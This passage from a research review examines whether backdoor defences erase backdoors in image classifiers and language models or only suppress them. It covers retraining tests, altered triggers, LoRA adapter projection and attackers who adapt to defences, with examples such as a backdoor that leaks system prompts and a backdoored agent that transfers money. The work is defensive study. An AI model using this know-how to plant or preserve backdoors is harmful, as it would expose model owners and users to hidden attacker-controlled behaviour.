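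This would add little work to an experiment like CROW's. A twin contains no trigger, so one twin per base model and training recipe could serve for all five attacks. Running CROW also takes only minutes.

A defender who has downloaded a suspect model can't build an exact twin without the attacker's training data. Xu and colleagues suggest using an independently trained clean model with the same architecture and training recipe instead. In their image experiments, the average error of this substitute was between 0.12 and 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU. It was more than 1.5 points for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and ANP, so the defender would have to average over several clean models. A model with a different architecture can help rank defences by how much performance they lose, but can't measure the size of that loss.

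## Tests of whether the backdoor is gone or only suppressed

A purified model can score well on every quality test and stop responding to the trigger, yet still contain most of its backdoor. ASR measures only how the model responds to a particular trigger right after the defence. The weights that connect the trigger to the attacker's behaviour may be almost intact, with one small change blocking the connection.

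Suppose a backdoor consists of just two weights. Weight a detects the trigger, and weight b turns that detection into the attacker's reply. If x is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the reply gets the score

$$s = b \cdot a \cdot x, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial b} = a x, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial a} = b x$$

Setting only weight b to zero suppresses the backdoor. The model stops giving the attacker's reply, but weight a still detects the trigger, so the derivative with respect to b isn't zero and a little training on triggered inputs restores b. Setting both weights to zero erases the backdoor, because both derivatives are then zero and the old connection doesn't help later training relearn it.

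Real networks are too complicated to inspect this way, so researchers look for suppressed backdoors indirectly:

- They retrain the purified model briefly on a few triggered examples and see whether ASR jumps.
- They alter the trigger slightly and see whether it works again.
- They compare the purified model's internal activity on triggered inputs with that of the backdoored model.

Each test needs a never-poisoned model as a control, because enough poisoned examples will plant a backdoor in any model, and small perturbations can cause errors in a clean one. The tests also require the trigger, so a real defender, who doesn't know it, can't run them.

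The way researchers count successful attacks can also hide a surviving backdoor. Suppose a trigger makes a model refuse with one fixed sentence, and the attack success rate (ASR) counts only that exact sentence. After a defence, 5 of 100 triggered prompts get the sentence, 60 get a refusal in other words, and 35 get a good answer. The ASR is 5%, but the model still refuses 65% of the prompts. If it answers 70 of the same prompts well without the trigger, the trigger still halves the number of good answers. A defender who uses this ASR to choose settings could also miss those that restore the most good answers. Checking for keywords common in refusals catches more of them but misses wrong or useless answers.

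### Brief retraining of purified image classifiers

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), who also developed FST, ran the retraining test on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They retrained each purified network for a few epochs on clean images and a handful of triggered images with the attacker's label. They used only a handful because even a clean network would have learned the backdoor from more.

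They used two controls, a never-poisoned network and "exact purification", in which the defender knows the trigger and trains the network to label triggered images correctly. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the ASRs averaged over four attacks were:

| Network | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
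| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

All five practical defences suppressed the backdoors without erasing them. When the attacker poisoned 5% of the training images, ANP did best on average, but the attack success rate (ASR) of the BadNets backdoor still returned to 100% after retraining. ASR before retraining was a poor predictor of ASR afterwards, since FST had the lowest of the five before and one of the highest after. When the attacker poisoned 10% of the images, FT-SAM did best, with an average ASR of 78.2% after retraining.

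An attacker usually can't retrain a purified network, but its owner may later fine-tune it for another purpose, possibly on poisoned data. Even fine-tuning on clean images can restore the backdoor, as it did in the BadNets network that Iwahana and colleagues had pruned.

Min, Qin and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can return without any change to the purified network. Small perturbations added to triggered images raised ASR by 66 points on average. The perturbations rarely affected clean images or networks that had never been poisoned, so they seem to have acted on what remained of the backdoor. Perturbations made for one defence also partly worked on networks purified with others, where ASR averaged 32.1%.

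### Moving further from the backdoored weights

To find out why exact purification lasted, Min, Qin and colleagues mixed the backdoored weights W₀ with the purified weights W₁:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

They measured the attack success rate (ASR) for different mixtures of purified and backdoored weights. With exact purification, ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other defences, it rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half. They conclude that these other defences stop at a solution too close to the backdoored network, so a little retraining can restore the backdoor.

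Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), moves the network further away. It solves

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L\left( W + \rho \, \frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|} \right) \right]$$

where L is the classification loss on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. Each step moves the weights a distance ρ back towards the backdoored network, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the current weights W. FT-SAM uses a similar step, but it doesn't aim at the backdoored network.

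In the CIFAR-10 test above, PAM's average ASR was 2.2% before retraining and 4.6% after it. PAM uses triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, but the ASR of networks treated with BTI-DBF itself returned to 92.1% after retraining, so the reconstructed triggers alone can't explain PAM's lower ASR. PAM's average ASR after retraining was 0.95% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet.

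PAM can reduce accuracy by more than the 2% or so given in the paper's summary. That figure is right for CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet average accuracy fell from 73.10% to 68.23%. The CIFAR-10 experiments also used a larger ρ for two of the attacks than for the other two, and a defender wouldn't know which attack to expect. The paper suggests choosing ρ by its effect on clean accuracy. It leaves language models to later work.

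### Altered triggers and internal measurements

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for a single small change to the trigger that would make it work on many images again. They tested six defences against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, once with access to the purified network's weights and once with only its outputs. The average ASRs were:

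| Defence | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

SAU was the most resistant defense when the attacker saw only the model's outputs. When the attacker knew the weights, I-BAU had the lowest average attack success rate, mainly because one attack, IAB, reached only 21.78%.

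Most of the backdoor's apparent return on CIFAR-10 could be ordinary adversarial vulnerability, because the same procedure worked almost as well on networks that had never been poisoned. With known weights, it succeeded 93.92% of the time on purified networks and 85.00% on never-poisoned ones. With outputs only, the figures were 59.93% and 56.98%. The evidence that the backdoor survives purification is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where altered triggers worked on 71.04% of images in purified networks and 39.76% in clean ones when the weights were known.

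Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of the backdoor's internal activity remained. They selected the neurons that the trigger affects most and compared their activity on triggered images between networks. The backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) is

$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \frac{S_\ell(\text{purified}, \text{backdoored}) - S_\ell(\text{clean}, \text{backdoored})}{1 - S_\ell(\text{clean}, \text{backdoored})}$$

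where N is the number of layers and S is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical activity. If a purified network has a similarity of 0.7 to the backdoored one at every layer, and a clean network has 0.4, the BEC is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the purified network resembles the backdoored one no more than a clean network does.

The BEC stayed well above zero after every defence. It was relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, which all use adversarial perturbation, and especially high for FST. The high value would fit with FST resetting the final layer, which can cut the link to the target class while leaving much of the backdoor activity in earlier layers. For most attacks, a higher BEC was associated with a higher ASR for altered triggers.

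A high BEC doesn't prove that the backdoor survived. The defender made the purified network by adjusting the backdoored one, so the two would be similar in many ways unrelated to the trigger. Also comparing the networks on neurons that the trigger doesn't affect would show how much of the similarity comes from this shared origin.

### Suppression in LoRA adapters

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, brought the retraining test to language models in November 2026. They studied LoRA adapters, which people often share separately from the base model. With an adapter, a layer computes

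$$h = Wx + \beta B A x$$

where W is the base model's weight matrix, A and B are the adapter's two thin matrices, and β is a constant. The defender knows that the base model is clean, an advantage that users of CROW or BEEAR don't need.

The main defence they studied compares the adapter's output with and without a suffix on the prompt, finds the direction u in which the output changes most, and removes it from B:

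$$B' = (I - u u^\top) B$$

This takes a few seconds and no training. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it cut ASR from 60.4% to zero. In a test with three triggers, harmless suffixes such as "thank you" worked as well as the real triggers, because B has a dominant direction that shows up with almost any suffix. Across seven model configurations, the defence failed only on Spark-X2.6-4B, where the backdoor was spread over all eight adapter channels.

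Fu and Gao then trained the purified models on five poisoned examples. The ASRs on twelve test prompts were:

| Starting model | Before | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned base model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One direction removed from B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| NEEDLE | 58.3% | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA-Patch, another projection method | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapter retrained on 100 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 66.7% |
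| Adapter retrained on 5,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |

The result after one pass is strong evidence of suppression, because the same five examples had no effect on the clean base model. The purified model's loss on these examples during that pass was also much lower, at 0.399 compared with 2.270 for the clean model. Models purified with LoRA versions of fine-pruning and ANP rebounded to between 91.7% and 100%. After two passes, the test no longer distinguishes an old backdoor from a new one, because even the clean model has learned the backdoor.

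The defence resembles setting b to zero and leaving a intact. The gradient for B is proportional to Ax, so as long as A responds to the trigger, training can restore the direction that the defender removed. In the main test, however, Fu and Gao merged the purified adapter into the base model and trained a new one, so the old A was no longer trained separately. The model's head start came from the 58.3% of the adapter's original response to the trigger that the projection had left in place.

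Six rounds of projection on both A and B reduced this remainder to 12.4%. The attack success rate after one pass of retraining then fell from 100% to zero. The rate after two passes stayed at 100%, but the clean base model also reaches 100% at that point, and matching the clean model is the most one can expect from erasure.

The size of the weight change didn't explain these results. Fu and Gao added enough random noise to more than double the size of the poisoned adapter's weight change, and the backdoor still returned to 100% after one pass. But when they randomly rotated the adapter's output directions without changing its size, one pass had no effect. This qualifies the idea behind PAM, because moving away from the backdoored weights helps only if it disrupts the connection that the backdoor uses.

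The adapters retrained on clean data resisted the second pass better than the clean base model did. Their training had apparently made the attacker's reply harder to learn. They can't have contained less of the backdoor than the base model, which contained none. Fu and Gao imitated the effect of this training by filling the space freed by projection with directions from a benign adapter. ASR after two passes was 25.0% on the twelve prompts and 43.3% in a test with 50 prompts and three runs.

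Most of these experiments used one very small model, and with twelve prompts, each success raises the ASR by 8.3 percentage points. Neither this study nor the two on image classifiers tested CROW, BEEAR or latent adversarial training, so the low ASRs for those methods could mean that they erase backdoors or only suppress them.

### Backdoors that persist through further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for a new task, as many owners do, can also test whether a backdoor lasts. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted a backdoor that leaks the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, and then fine-tuned the model to classify news articles. The backdoor partly survived. Accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that started clean, so it would have given the owner no reason to suspect a backdoor.

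*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses a longer sequence, in which the user fine-tunes a poisoned film-review classifier on clean reviews and then trains it on programming and mathematics. This separates the attempt to remove the backdoor from the ordinary training that follows. The same design would be useful for testing CROW, because a purified model might have a low attack success rate after the defence and a higher one after a month of unrelated updates.

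Huang and colleagues found that a model can keep recognising a trigger after the trigger stops causing the malicious action. Three agents that they had trained to announce the planted trigger and decline the action still announced the trigger every time.

They also tested one repaired agent on the attacker's trigger. Its original backdoor transferred money when certain network addresses appeared. They used a tool that estimates which words each layer's hidden state favours. The agent again gave its normal reply, but words related to the trigger remained among the ten most favoured in some intermediate layers.

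Such traces are weak evidence that the backdoor could return, because trigger-related words were also prominent before the repair when the agent saw a harmless address and behaved normally. Retraining the repaired agent and a never-poisoned one on the same few examples would show whether the traces give an attacker any advantage.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who expects a particular defence can try to design a backdoor that survives it. Min and colleagues, who developed CROW, did not test it against such a backdoor, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) reports attack success rates of about 84% to 96% after CROW when part of the backdoor was in the hardware, but the attack was not adapted to CROW.

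Fu and Gao tested attackers who knew about their projection defence. Some used several triggers with different malicious replies, and another applied a mild form of the projection while training the backdoor. The defence still reduced the attack success rate to zero in these cases. When attackers used stronger countermeasures, the backdoor failed to form.

These tests measured attack success rate (ASR) right after the defence, but a backdoor that returns later may be enough for an attacker. The failure on Spark-X2.6-4B also shows that a backdoor can survive the one-direction projection if it is spread widely enough, even when nobody designed it to.

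In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft planted backdoors by editing fewer than ten neurons. In their main experiments, they tested ways to detect the edits but did not test any fine-tuning defence.
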